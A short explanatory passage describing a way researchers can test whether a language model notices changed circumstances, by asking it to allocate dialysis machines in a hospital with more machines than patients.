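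Researchers can check whether a model notices that circumstances have changed by asking it who should get a dialysis machine in a hospital that has more machines than patients. If the model points out that everyone can be treated, it has noticed that there is no longer a reason to choose, but if it starts comparing the patients' jobs and families, it is repeating the old debate about scarce machines.
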